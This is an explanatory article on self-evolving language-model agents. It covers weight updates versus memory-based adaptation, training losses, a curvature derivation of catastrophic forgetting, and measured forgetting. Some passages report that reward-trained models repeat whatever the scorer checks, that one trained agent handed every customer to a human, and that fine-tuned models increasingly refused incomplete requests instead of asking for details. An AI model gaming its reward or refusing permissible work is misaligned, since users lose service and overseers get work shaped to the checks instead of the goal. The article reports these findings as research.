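# Self-evolving language-model agents: how weight updates can erode pretrained knowledge, and how memory can replace them

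## Agents that change their own goals and strategies

A self-evolving agent is an AI system that revises itself from its own experience. It combines a large language model, which learns from text and produces text, with software that lets the model plan, use tools, see the results and continue until a task is done. Most agents keep the configuration their designers gave them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng et al., 2025) describes how this causes problems in customer service. Each time the company launches products, changes its policies or receives requests nobody foresaw, engineers have to reconfigure the agent by hand. A self-evolving agent would make some of those revisions itself. It might change its goals or how it breaks a task into steps.

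### Weights and context

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units connected to one another. The strengths of these connections are the model's weights, also called parameters, and large models have billions of them. Training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes on examples.

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and largest round of training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and exposes the model to billions or trillions of pieces of content. Any later training that changes the weights is fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example replies and adjust the weights to make each token (a word or fragment of a word) in those replies more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model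 makes its own attempts, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable.

When people then use the model, its weights normally stay the same, but the context changes from one use to the next. The context is all the text the model can read as it replies: the prompt (instructions and material from a developer or user), the conversation so far, and whatever the surrounding software has fetched. Material in the context often improves the model's performance on a task, which is called in-context learning. For example, a model given five invoices with the correct expense codes will usually code a sixth more accurately, without any training. The gain lasts only while the examples remain in the context, and the context window limits how much text the model can take in at once. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and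 colleagues (2026) point out that keeping one experience in the context leaves less room for others, and that reading them takes extra computation.

### The parts of an agent

An agent's profile describes its role. *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems in which several agents work together, includes the agent's characteristics, capabilities, behaviours and constraints in the profile. In a software project, one agent might have a product manager's profile and another an engineer's. Designers can write the profile themselves, have a model generate it, or derive it from a dataset.

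In most agents the profile is text in the prompt, and an early experiment showed how much agents depend on that text. *Self-Adaptive Large Language Model (LLM)-Based Multiagent Systems* (Nascimento, Alencar and Cowan, 2023) describes a small book market in which GPT-4 played the buyers and sellers. GPT-4's API kept no message history, so each round started with only the prompt. Until the researchers added the earlier exchanges to the prompt, the agents could not hold a consistent persona, and one behaved like a secret agent from a film.

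A goal specifies the result the agent should bring about. In the book market, the sellers' prompt set the goal of maximising their earnings and the rule that a seller with an unsold book after three rounds would lose. Planning turns a goal into steps. The simplest kind, as Fang and colleagues describe it, breaks the task into a list of sub-tasks and works through them. More flexible methods alternate between reasoning and acting, so each result can change the rest of the plan.

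An agent's short-term memory holds the record of the current task and disappears when the task ends. Its long-term memory is kept in files or a database outside the model, and software searches it and copies the relevant entries into the context. Tools are functions the agent can call, such as one that searches the web or issues a refund. The harness is everything around the model: the system prompt, the memory, the tools and the code that controls them.

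### What "self-evolution" covers

Guo and colleagues distinguish memory from self-evolution. An agent with memory stores records of past interactions and feedback and retrieves the useful ones before it acts, particularly records of successful actions towards similar goals. A self-evolving agent modifies itself by changing its initial goals and planning strategies, and it may train itself on feedback or logs of its communication with other agents.

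The distinction is useful because an agent that looks up a failed refund keeps the same instructions, while an agent that rewrites its instructions will behave differently even when it looks nothing up. But the definition covers both rewriting a sentence in a prompt and retraining a neural network. The three systems that Guo and colleagues cite as self-evolution, all from 2023, differ on this point.

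The book market is one of them. Its agents had their roles and goals in the prompt and adapted through text added to it. The researchers made the most consequential edits, adjusting the starting prompts until the simulation ran successfully. Once they included the current round number, agents that had haggled endlessly began to account for the limited time and closed their sales.

*ProAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays a cooperative cooking game. At each step, the agent predicts in words what its teammate intends to do, picks a skill to match, and compares the prediction with what the teammate then does. If the prediction was wrong, the agent stores a correction in its memory and uses it to make the next plan. Its strategy changes during play without any training or fine-tuning.

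*Adapting LLM Agents with Universal Feedback in Communication* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces Learning through Communication, a system that changes the model itself. It alternates between exploring and updating. While exploring, the agent acts in an environment or talks to other agents, and a buffer stores the text along with rewards of −1, 0 or 1. While updating, the system fine-tunes the agent's model, Llama-7B, on that buffer. The training objective is the sum of a term that rewards the model for predicting the recorded text and a term that makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The resulting agents beat versions trained only with supervised fine-tuning by 3.6% to 12% on tests that included household tasks in a text game and school mathematics.

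A parametric update changes the language model's weights. Non-parametric adaptation leaves the weights frozen and changes what surrounds the model. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) gives retrieved documents, an external memory and a compressed version of earlier context as examples. Looking up an old case and rewriting a goal in the prompt are both non-parametric, although Guo and colleagues would call the first memory and the second self-evolution. Their distinction is also hard to apply in practice, because a stored note such as "ask which order before cancelling" is both a memory and a strategy.

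In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) call an agent self-evolving only if its updates come from its own experience and persistently affect how it acts, and if it can explore or start learning on its own initiative. They apply these criteria loosely because few current systems are fully autonomous. ProAgent is a borderline case for persistence because its record of recent play is a fixed-length buffer that drops the oldest entries, so a correction about a teammate may not last long.

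### Behaviour as a function of text and weights

Researchers have a compact way to write all this down. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GDPevo*, a benchmark of self-evolution on business tasks, treat an agent's behaviour as a sample from a probability distribution:

P(y | C, θ)

Here y is the output, θ (theta) is the weights, C is the context, and the vertical bar means "given". Because the model produces one token at a time, the probability of a whole reply is a product, P(y₁ | C, θ) × P(y₂ | C, y₁, θ) and so on, with each token joining the context for the next. Zhou and colleagues count prompts, memories, skills (written procedures for a kind of task) and even the harness code as part of C, the code because it determines which text reaches the model.

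Learning from experience then means applying an update rule. If E is the experience, that is, the trajectories (full records of attempts at a task) together with any scores or comments on them, the rule can take one of two forms:

Parametric: θ′ = F(θ, E), with C unchanged

Non-parametric: C′ = G(C, E), with θ unchanged

F might be a run of reinforcement learning, and G might be a step in which the model reads its failed attempts and writes a new instruction. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent pair of rules and counts only changes that outlast a task as self-improvement. This excludes the task's working state, such as an intermediate plan, which the agent normally discards when the task ends.

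The model uses the same θ for every reply, so a change to θ can shift P(y | C, θ) for every possible C. A change to a stored instruction affects a reply only when the harness loads that instruction.

### One lesson, learned both ways

Suppose a food-delivery company runs a customer-service agent. A customer with two open orders writes "please cancel my order", and the agent cancels the wrong one. This happens several times in a week. The agent should learn to ask for missing details before acting.

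To put the lesson into the weights, engineers search the logs for conversations that went wrong, cut each one off just before the mistake, and add the reply the agent should have given, such as "Which of your two orders do you mean?" Fine-tuning on these examples makes the model more likely to ask such questions in similar situations. Alternatively, engineers let the model try several replies in a simulated version of the conversation and reward those that end with the right order cancelled. Both methods produce new weights, which the company has to test before release.

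A person or the agent itself adds the lesson to the instructions as a rule: "If the customer has more than one open order and has not said which, ask before cancelling or refunding." The harness loads the instructions at the start of each conversation, so the rule applies from the next customer onwards.

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed agent that is improved through both the text it reads and its weights. The Chinese company Meituan uses it for food-delivery customer service in seven regions, and its business rules are in the text. A more powerful outside model inspects the agent's conversations around the clock and determines whether each confirmed failure came from the agent's model or from something around it, such as a faulty rule or tool, which staff then repair directly. When the model is at fault, the system cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision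 and prepares a correction. The model makes its own decision at that point, and training moves its probabilities towards those of a teacher, which is a copy of the same model that is also given the diagnosis and the correction. Over five rounds, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model the agent was meant to replace.

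A new strategy is easier to inspect when it is written as text than when it is trained into the model's weights. Anyone with access to the instruction file can read a written rule, and a manager can object to its wording. A trained habit is spread over the weights (31 billion of them in Meituan's model), so staff have to run the model to find out what it has learned. One of the training methods that Jiang and colleagues tried, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies, produced a model that handed customers over to a human immediately and passed only 15.1% of simulated cases. Nobody had written that strategy down, and it was discovered only in testing. Staff can see from a written rule what the agent has been told, but they still have to check that it complies.

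A lesson stored as text is easy to undo, because someone can delete the rule and the next conversation runs without it. Weights have no separate rule to delete, so the company can either restore an earlier copy of the model, which discards everything else it learned since, or train it again and hope to remove only the unwanted habit. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes methods for removing specific knowledge from weights as immature. It cites this, the difficulty of auditing weights, and the cost of updating them as the reasons most deployed agents keep their memories in stores that people can inspect. Some methods make this easier by training a small set of add-on weights that engineers can detach. *Always-On Agents* (2026) proposes a test for any kind of adaptation, which is worth having only if the system can identify and revert the specific change that later caused a failure.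 A long instruction file can fail this test too, if dozens of rules interact and nobody knows which one caused the failure.

Unlike a trained habit, every rule stored as text takes up room in the context and adds to the computation needed for each reply. Ren and colleagues describe changes to the harness as faster and easier to reverse, and changes to the model as slower but more stable, with gains that carry over to many tasks. Business rules that change often are better kept as text. In Meituan's case, a revised policy reaches the running agent only through its input until the next round of training. The training data therefore mix failures from different versions of the policy, each judged by the rules in force at the time, so that the model learns to follow whichever policy it is given instead of memorising one.

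### The question of forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a neural network is trained on something new. It can happen because many tasks share the same weights, so an adjustment that helps with one task may overwrite what another relied on. After training on cancelled orders, the agent might ask better questions but become worse at arithmetic or Portuguese. Researchers measure the loss by scoring the model on the older tasks before and after the update. Gao and colleagues describe the aim as a balance between stability (preserving existing knowledge) and plasticity (acquiring new knowledge).

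Changing C while leaving θ fixed cannot erase anything learned in pretraining, because restoring the old C restores the old distribution P(y | C, θ) exactly. But an agent at work runs with the new C, and the new text can still make it worse at tasks it used to handle. Zhou and colleagues found that, even with frozen weights, skills that agents had written after studying solved examples from one business domain could lower their scores in others. Experiments have to measure how often this happens and how it compares with the losses from training.

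## Training new strategies into the weights, and how it overwrites old knowledge

An agent that learns through its weights works in a loop. It attempts tasks, and its software records the attempts, scores or corrects them, and trains the model on the result. The updated model then produces the next batch of records. *A Survey on Self-Evolution of Large Language Models* (Tao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) divides the loop into four phases: the model acquires experience, refines it by discarding or improving flawed records, updates itself, and is evaluated to set the objective for the next round.

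### A night of training

*Sleep-Time Training* (Liu, He et al., 2026) runs this loop once a day for a personal assistant, while its user is away. The benchmark has one fictional user, a start-up co-founder who wants help with email, meetings, travel and research. In one task, the agent has to find the user's correspondence with a professor, check the linked documents and prepare a reply. The user prefers the agent to leave such replies as drafts, but does not say so in every request.

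The nightly training has two stages. In the first, the agent attempts each of the day's 20 tasks four times, and a second model, GPT-5.6-Luna, writes corrected versions of two of the attempts. Software runs the corrected actions in a fresh copy of the simulated services, so the recorded tool results are genuine. It rejects any version that fails its checks, and the accepted records become examples for supervised fine-tuning.

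In the second stage, the agent tries the tasks again. GPT-5.6-Luna finds the earliest faulty step in an attempt and replaces only that step, and the agent continues from there. The repair repeats if the result still has faults. In a separate scoring call, GPT-5.6-Luna then marks the original and repaired attempts as successes or failures, and reinforcement learning uses these marks. After four rounds, the new weights are ready for the next day. For a model with 4 billion weights, the whole process took about an hour and a half on eight processors.

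Other systems train while the agent is working. In *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a server answers users, scores earlier replies and trains the model in parallel. The scores depend on what happened after each reply. A passing software test counts as a success, and a user having to repeat a request as a sign of failure. A judging model votes +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward. If the user explained what the agent should have done, the judge condenses the explanation into a hint, and training moves the model towards the reply it would give with that hint in its prompt. In simulations, the model adapted to a user's preferences within about ten sessions.

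### The supervised loss

A loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on its training material. Training first computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. It then moves all the weights a short distance in the opposite direction:

θ′ = θ − ηg

Here g is the gradient and η (eta) is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step.

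In supervised fine-tuning, the loss for one example is

L_SFT(θ) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | C, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, θ)

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the example reply. If the model already gives a token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. The largest contributions therefore come from tokens the model would hardly ever have written. Liu and colleagues compute the loss only on the agent's own messages and skip the user's requests and the tool results, which the agent does not have to produce.

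This loss makes the model more likely to reproduce the examples' wording and actions, whoever wrote them. It treats every token in them as correct, including incidental phrasing. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, raising the probability of the example's token lowers the total probability of the others, even if some of them would have been just as good.

### The reinforcement-learning loss

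Reinforcement learning aims to increase the average reward of the model's own attempts, so the loss is that average with a minus sign. Its gradient, known as the policy gradient, is

∇L_RL(θ) = −average of [A × ∇ log P(y | C, θ)]

where y is one attempt and A is its advantage, a measure of how much better it did than the model's other attempts. The expression after A is the same one that appears in supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning amounts to imitating the attempts with a positive advantage and steering away from those with a negative one.

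Liu and colleagues use a common version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same task. It calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. GRPO also limits each update. Once the probability of a token in an above-average attempt has risen by a set proportion (28% in this case), raising it further does not improve the training objective.

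If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This is why Liu and colleagues first fine-tune on corrected examples. On their benchmark, the 4-billion-weight model scored 24.3 out of 100 with supervised training alone, 23.7 with reinforcement learning alone, and 40.8 with both.

Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. That can differ from what the engineers wanted, because the reward depends only on what the scorer checks.

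### Three systems that train on their own output

Learning through Communication, the 2023 system from Wang and colleagues, weights the two losses as follows:

L = β × L_LM + L_RL

L_LM is the supervised loss on the recorded conversation, and β sets how much it counts. The buffer of recorded text marks who wrote each token, and the reinforcement term treats only the agent's own tokens as actions. L_LM also trains the agent to imitate other agents' replies and to predict the environment's responses.

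The conversations differed by task. In the household game, a single agent wrote out its reasoning and acted. For questions that required facts from more than one Wikipedia article, one agent analysed the situation and advised another, which acted. In school mathematics, GPT-4 played a teacher that corrected the student's answer, then set and scored a similar problem so that the student would learn more than one solution by heart.

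The trained agent completed 90% of the household tasks on average, compared with 77% for a model fine-tuned only on successful records. Its prompts were 189 tokens long, compared with 1,744 for an untrained model, which needed worked examples. Training had moved what those examples supplied into the weights. For a time, the supervised part of the loss rose while the reinforcement part fell, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the fall may have caused the rise.

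*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier system that trained a model on its own correct reasoning, shows how closely the two losses are related. The researchers started with GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, and 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge that came with answers but no explanations. Given ten worked examples, the model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for every question. The software kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer and used it for fine-tuning. The resulting model was better, and it tried all the questions again.

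Zelikman and colleagues point out that this is approximately reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The zeros remove the failed attempts from the policy gradient, which leaves the supervised gradient on the successes. The model therefore learns nothing from questions it always answers wrongly, as in GRPO when a whole group fails. To get around this, the researchers showed the model the right answer to each question it had missed and had it write reasoning that led to that answer. They then trained the model on this reasoning as if it had been written without seeing the answer.

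The final model answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for the same model fine-tuned to answer without reasoning and 73.0% for a model thirty times larger. However, the filter checks only the answer. Each question has five options, so a random guess passes one time in five, and the faulty reasoning that came with it is added to the training set.

In STaR, Zelikman and colleagues restarted each round of training from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting. This also prevents damage to the weights in one round from carrying over to the next. A long-running agent could do the same only if it kept all its past training data and retrained on all of it at every update.

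*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage and produces a "self-edit", for example a list of things the passage implies. An inner loop fine-tunes the model on the self-edit, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. An outer loop rewards the self-edits that led to better answers, so the model learns to write more useful ones. GRPO was unstable here, so the researchers instead kept the self-edits that improved the answers and fine-tuned the model on those, much as in STaR.

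Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions in the SEAL experiment. Fine-tuning it on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%. Adding implications that the model wrote before any reinforcement learning raised the figure to 39.7%, and using implications from the much larger GPT-4.1 instead raised it to 46.3%. After two rounds of SEAL's outer reinforcement learning loop, the model's own implications raised it to 47.0%. In a second experiment, on a small set of visual puzzles, a model chose how to vary the training examples and which learning rate to use. It solved 72.5% of the puzzles, compared with 20% before it had learned to make these choices.

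*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit more broadly, as any executable procedure by which a system modifies itself, including changes to the code around the model. SEAL restricts the model to choosing training data and settings, but the model still influences how its own weights change. Its reward depends only on the passage it has just read, so the reward does not fall if a self-edit damages something else. When Zweiger and colleagues had the model learn one passage after another, its scores on earlier passages gradually declined.

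### Trained goals are tendencies

Training an agent to leave replies as drafts makes actions such as saving a draft more probable in situations like those in the training data, but it does not store the engineers' goal as a separate item. The gradient changes every weight that affects the probabilities of these actions, so it can also unintentionally change the agent's other answers, which come from the same weights.

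Liu and colleagues tested what their agent had learned to aim for by removing hints about the user's preferences from the requests. The agent scored 40.8 when the request stated one of three preferences and 39.3 when it stated none. They conclude that the weights now carry the preferences, though such tests can be hard to interpret.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. ReasoningBank, one of the comparison systems, leaves the weights frozen and retrieves stored strategies. Its score was much lower, but it rose from 20.9 to 23.5 when the hints disappeared. An agent can therefore keep a steady score without the hints even if its weights have learned nothing. The score is also the product of three quantities (how much of the task the agent completed, how few steps it took and how well it followed the preferences), so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the preferences.

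### How a step towards a new task damages an old one

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, derive how much one training step harms what the agent could already do. Let L_old be the loss on the old tasks and g the gradient of the loss on the new task. Training moves the weights by Δ = −ηg. For a small step, the old loss afterwards is approximately

L_old(θ + Δ) ≈ L_old(θ) + g_oldᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

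The second term is the slope of the old loss multiplied by the step. The third accounts for curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes. H, the Hessian matrix, holds the curvature of the old loss for every pair of weights.

Suppose that the weights are at a local minimum of the old loss, like a ball at the bottom of a bowl. The ground there is level, so g_old is zero and the second term disappears. Putting −ηg in place of Δ in the third term gives

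rise in old loss ≈ (η²/2) gᵀHg

The minus sign disappears because g appears twice. gᵀHg is large if the old-task loss curves steeply in the direction of the step, and close to zero if the loss is nearly flat in that direction. At a minimum of the old-task loss, gᵀHg cannot be negative, so in this approximation the step either harms the old tasks or leaves them unchanged.

Because the new task's loss has a slope, the update lowers it by about η times the squared length of g. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the same division, with adaptation in the first-order term (η) and forgetting in the second-order term (η²).

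### A worked example

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the old loss has curvature 100 in the first weight and 1 in the second, with no interaction between them, so H = diag(100, 1). The learning rate η is 0.1, so η²/2 is 0.005, and the new-task gradient has length 1. The table gives the result for three gradient directions.

| New-task gradient g | gᵀHg | Old loss rises by | New loss falls by about |
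|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| (0.1, 0.995) | 1.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The damage a step does depends on its direction as well as its size. All three steps have the same length and produce the same gain on the new task, but the step along the first weight does 100 times as much damage as the step along the second. The step in the third row leans only slightly towards the steep direction and still does twice as much damage as the one in the second row.

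Halving the learning rate η to 0.05 cuts the damage along the steep direction by three quarters, to 0.125, but only halves the gain on the new task. Real training uses far smaller learning rates. Liu and colleagues used at most 0.00001 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.000001 for reinforcement learning.

Methods that try to avoid the steep directions have to approximate them, because H is too large to compute in full for a real model. For 4 billion weights, it would have 16 quintillion entries. Even the Fisher matrix, a related measure of which weights matter, takes too much computation and memory to estimate and store in full for a large language model, according to *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning*.

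Many systems, including SEAL and Learning through Communication, train only detachable add-on weights. While these are attached, the model computes every reply with both the original and the add-on weights, so the same reasoning applies to the changes the add-on weights can make.

### Limits of the derivation

The formula describes the loss only near its minimum, and the true loss may rise faster or slower further out. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) cautions that, for the same reason, reducing curvature is not guaranteed to limit forgetting when the weights change too much for the quadratic approximation to hold.

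The derivation also assumes that the model starts at a minimum for its old tasks. This is reasonable for pretraining as a whole, since a long training run leaves only a small gradient, as *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* points out. It is less reasonable for a single old task, such as handling refunds, on which the model may have had little training. The slope g_old is then not zero, and the change in the old loss includes the term −η g_oldᵀg, which can outweigh the curvature term when η is small. If the two gradients point in similar directions, this term is negative and the old task improves. Yu and colleagues likewise expect interference to be weak, or even beneficial, when old and new tasks draw on the same abilities.

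How much a weight update damages old knowledge depends on how steeply the old tasks' loss rises around its minimum, so a model can forget even if it starts close to that minimum. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) discusses a 2025 finding by Springer and colleagues that longer pretraining makes a model forget more in later fine-tuning. One possible explanation is that a model with a fixed number of weights has no room for both the old and the new material. Curvature can cause forgetting even in a model with plenty of room, because the new-task gradient contains no information about which directions are steep for the old tasks.

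The formula's most serious gap is that it covers only one step, while a training run takes many. After the first step, the model is no longer at the minimum, so the slope of the old loss also affects the damage. In the example, suppose that training takes ten steps along the steep direction, with η at 0.01. These bring the model to the same place as the single step of 0.1, where the old loss is 0.5 higher. Multiplying the formula's result for the first step, 0.005, by ten would give only 0.05. When every step points the same way, the damage grows with the square of the number of steps. It grows more slowly when the steps point in unrelated directions, because they partly cancel out.

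Yu and colleagues say the derivation explains every kind of self-evolution, including changes to stored skills and memories. But stored skills and memories are text, which has no gradient or Hessian, so the derivation is only an analogy for those changes. The researchers also report experiments on each kind of change.

### Why agents' own data make it worse

The data an agent collects at work covers few subjects. In *Sleep-Time Training*, one night's training uses 20 tasks from a single user. The gradients from such data tend to point in similar directions, so the damage from repeated steps compounds. Pretraining mixes so many subjects that a step that harms one of them is soon followed by examples that counteract the harm. But if none of the agent's tasks involve Portuguese, nothing in the data it collects will counteract a loss of Portuguese.

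The training text is also repetitive, particularly when the agent is failing. *No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that train every five steps during a task, using text from the task so far. The researchers measured repetition by comparing the words in each piece of training text with those in all earlier pieces. In successful attempts, the text kept introducing new words, while in failed attempts, repetition rose early and stayed high. For example, an agent that keeps trying the same locked door writes about the door each time, and training on those notes makes it more likely to try the door again. The researchers treat repetition as a warning sign and don't assume that it alone causes the failures.

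In the household game, ordinary training on the agent's own messages changed the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 50.7% to 53.1%, and that of Gemma-3-12B from 22.4% to 22.1%. Reducing the influence of repeated phrases raised the rates to 55.7% and 24.3%. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which had standard errors of about one to two points. The system discarded its add-on weights after each task, so the experiment shows how self-training can entrench a bad strategy within a task, but doesn't measure how much a model forgets over months.

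A lasting update affects the data for every later round. *Experience-Driven Online Learning for Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) describes this for an agent that recommends products and another that plays the customer. The weights after one round determine how the two agents behave in the next, and their behaviour supplies the next training data. A bad update doesn't change the remaining examples in a fixed dataset. But if a customer-service agent in a self-training loop becomes too quick to hand people over to a human, it will solve fewer problems itself, so later rounds will have fewer good examples to learn from.

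Training on corrections from a stronger model, as Liu and colleagues do, risks further forgetting. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the forgetting in one training step has an upper limit proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss, so a batch with four times the loss has twice the limit at the same learning rate. Loss is high on text to which the model assigns low probability, and this may well include another model's solutions.

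Finally, the tasks arrive in sequence, which Yu and colleagues describe as a series of task distributions D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on. At each stage, ordinary self-training minimises only the loss on the current distribution. The objective omits the losses on earlier distributions, so an update can increase them without penalty.

Liu and colleagues train their assistant this way, starting each night from the previous night's weights and using only that day's records. To keep later updates from overwriting earlier habits, they go through the supervised examples three times on the first night, twice on the second and once on the third. After the third night, the 4-billion-weight agent scored 45.4 on the first day's tasks, 48.4 on the second day's and 50.6 on the third day's.

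The final scores are lower on the older tasks, but they alone are not enough to tell whether the agent forgot anything, because the first day's tasks may be harder. They are also not a demanding test of retention. All three days use the same 20 kinds of task and the same user's preferences, so the third night's training also gives the agent practice at the first day's work. To detect a loss of pretrained knowledge, researchers have to test the model on subjects that never came up in its work.

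## How much trained agents forget

To check whether training has made a model forget general knowledge, many researchers use MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from computer science to marketing. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%.

In an early experiment of this kind, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023, *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*) fine-tuned models with 1 to 7 billion weights on five writing tasks in turn, such as simplifying text and writing headlines. The largest BLOOMZ model fell from 33.1% to 25.6% on MMLU, where guessing would score about 25%, and from 48.8% to 33.1% on reading comprehension. Smaller BLOOMZ models lost less on MMLU, possibly because their scores were lower to begin with; the smallest started at 27.2%. Earlier training on varied instructions also seemed to reduce forgetting.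 LLaMA-7B fell from 37.3% to 24.1%, while Alpaca-7B, the same model already trained on 52,000 example instructions, fell from 39.3% to 29.9%.

### Training on tool use

Agents normally read a description of their tools at the start of every task. In one industrial maintenance benchmark, an agent might have to work out which faults a chiller's sensors can detect. The descriptions of its 23 tools take up about 2,200 of the prompt's 2,400 tokens. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models to plan without these descriptions. QLoRA trains only add-on weights and compresses the original ones to save memory. The training data were about 1,700 examples, mostly facts about the tools and plans for using them.

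The models learned the tools. A judging model scored the plans from the best version of Gemma 4 E4B at 3.88 out of 5, compared with 2.88 for the untrained model with the tool descriptions in its prompt. But both models did worse after training on 100 general multiple-choice questions from a school science test, a test of everyday situations and MMLU. Gemma's accuracy fell from 84% to 67%, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 75% to 46%.

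After training, Gemma missed 21 questions it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered four it had previously missed. Such a lopsided result would rarely happen by chance. Compressing the weights does not explain the loss either, since the compressed model scored 87% before training. With a quarter as many add-on weights, Gemma scored 69% after training, only two points higher. Qwen3 may have lost more because its add-on weights make up a larger share of the model, but Shemla and colleagues point out that the two models also differ in design and pretraining.

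The results for single subjects are less reliable. Qwen3's score on logic questions fell from 75% to 25%, but the test had only about eight of them, so the drop is about four answers. Most of the results also come from a single training run.

Other training on tool calls has done less damage. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026), ordinary supervised fine-tuning lowered the average score on three general tests from 81.1 to 74.8.

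In *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on complete trajectories from an agent that fixes software bugs. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,000 trajectories and Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 5,000. The table gives the share of problems each model solved in at least one of three attempts, before and after training.

| Test | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
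|---|---|---|
| Fixing software faults (the training task) | 60.7% → 66.3% | 20.2% → 34.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 76.3% → 67.2% | 66.2% → 64.1% |
| Using tools over several turns | 55.5% → 50.0% | 51.0% → 24.0% |
| Programming problems | 50.0% → 40.0% | 76.7% → 68.3% |

The two models are about the same size and were trained on the same kind of record, but they lost different abilities. Qwen3.5-4B lost the most in science and programming. Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost more than half its score on tool use, even though it was trained on records of an agent using tools. It had apparently learned one software agent's way of working at the expense of others. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since the fall from 66.2% to 64.1% in science is a difference of only four questions.

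### Facts, reasoning and behaviour

Training on tool use might improve an agent's reasoning while damaging its store of facts. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis*, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on different sets of tool-use conversations, with 7,000 examples from each. Most sets raised the model's scores in school mathematics, school science and choosing how a description of an everyday event continues, but every set lowered its scores on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, which depend more on stored knowledge.

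Shi and colleagues suggest that learning to use tools strengthens logical reasoning. But Qwen3-8B-Base was a pretrained model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Almost any training on conversations might teach such a model to set out its answers properly, which would raise its scores on reasoning tests. When the researchers instead started with Qwen3 models already trained as assistants, the existing training sets typically made them worse even at agent tasks. The researchers' own set, which has more varied tools and longer chains of dependent steps, improved them.

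The results from Shemla and colleagues also count against a simple division between facts and reasoning. Their instruction-tuned Qwen3 model fell from 50% to 27% on the same test of everyday events where Qwen3-8B-Base improved. Developers usually build agents on instruction-tuned models, so losses in those models are more relevant.

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of abilities in seven finished assistants from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It combined 28 benchmarks to measure what a model can do, what it does by default and how reliably it follows instructions. The training data covered law and medicine, so the results apply to agents only by analogy.

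A narrow set of tests can miss forgetting. After training on legal material, one of the models, a Qwen model with 80 billion weights, scored 0.4% higher on a harder version of MMLU and 0.7% higher on a test of instruction following, but 16.4% lower on multilingual tests.

After supervised fine-tuning on the legal data, the Llama models lost 4.3% on knowledge and skills, 8.2% on reasoning, 13.5% on instruction following and 7.2% on tool use, relative to their original scores. They also lost 16.6% on keeping track of a conversation over several turns, and up to 29.4% on multilingual tests. The Qwen models lost only 2.1% on instruction following. The Gemma models lost 11.3% on knowledge and skills, mainly because they became worse at mathematics and programming.

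Default behaviour changed more than ability. The Gemma models' willingness to attempt tasks with missing information fell by 54.9%, and their replies became 39.3% less wordy. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that such changes are not always harmful, since some users prefer short replies. A customer-service agent should also hesitate when a request is incomplete, but it should then ask for the missing detail. These models increasingly refused instead.

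How much the models forgot depended heavily on the type of training. Under matched conditions, they lost 12.7% on average after supervised fine-tuning and 2.7% after training on pairs of better and worse replies. Larger models did not consistently forget less, which is some reason to take the agent studies seriously even though most use models with 3 to 8 billion weights. None of those studies tests the largest commercial systems.

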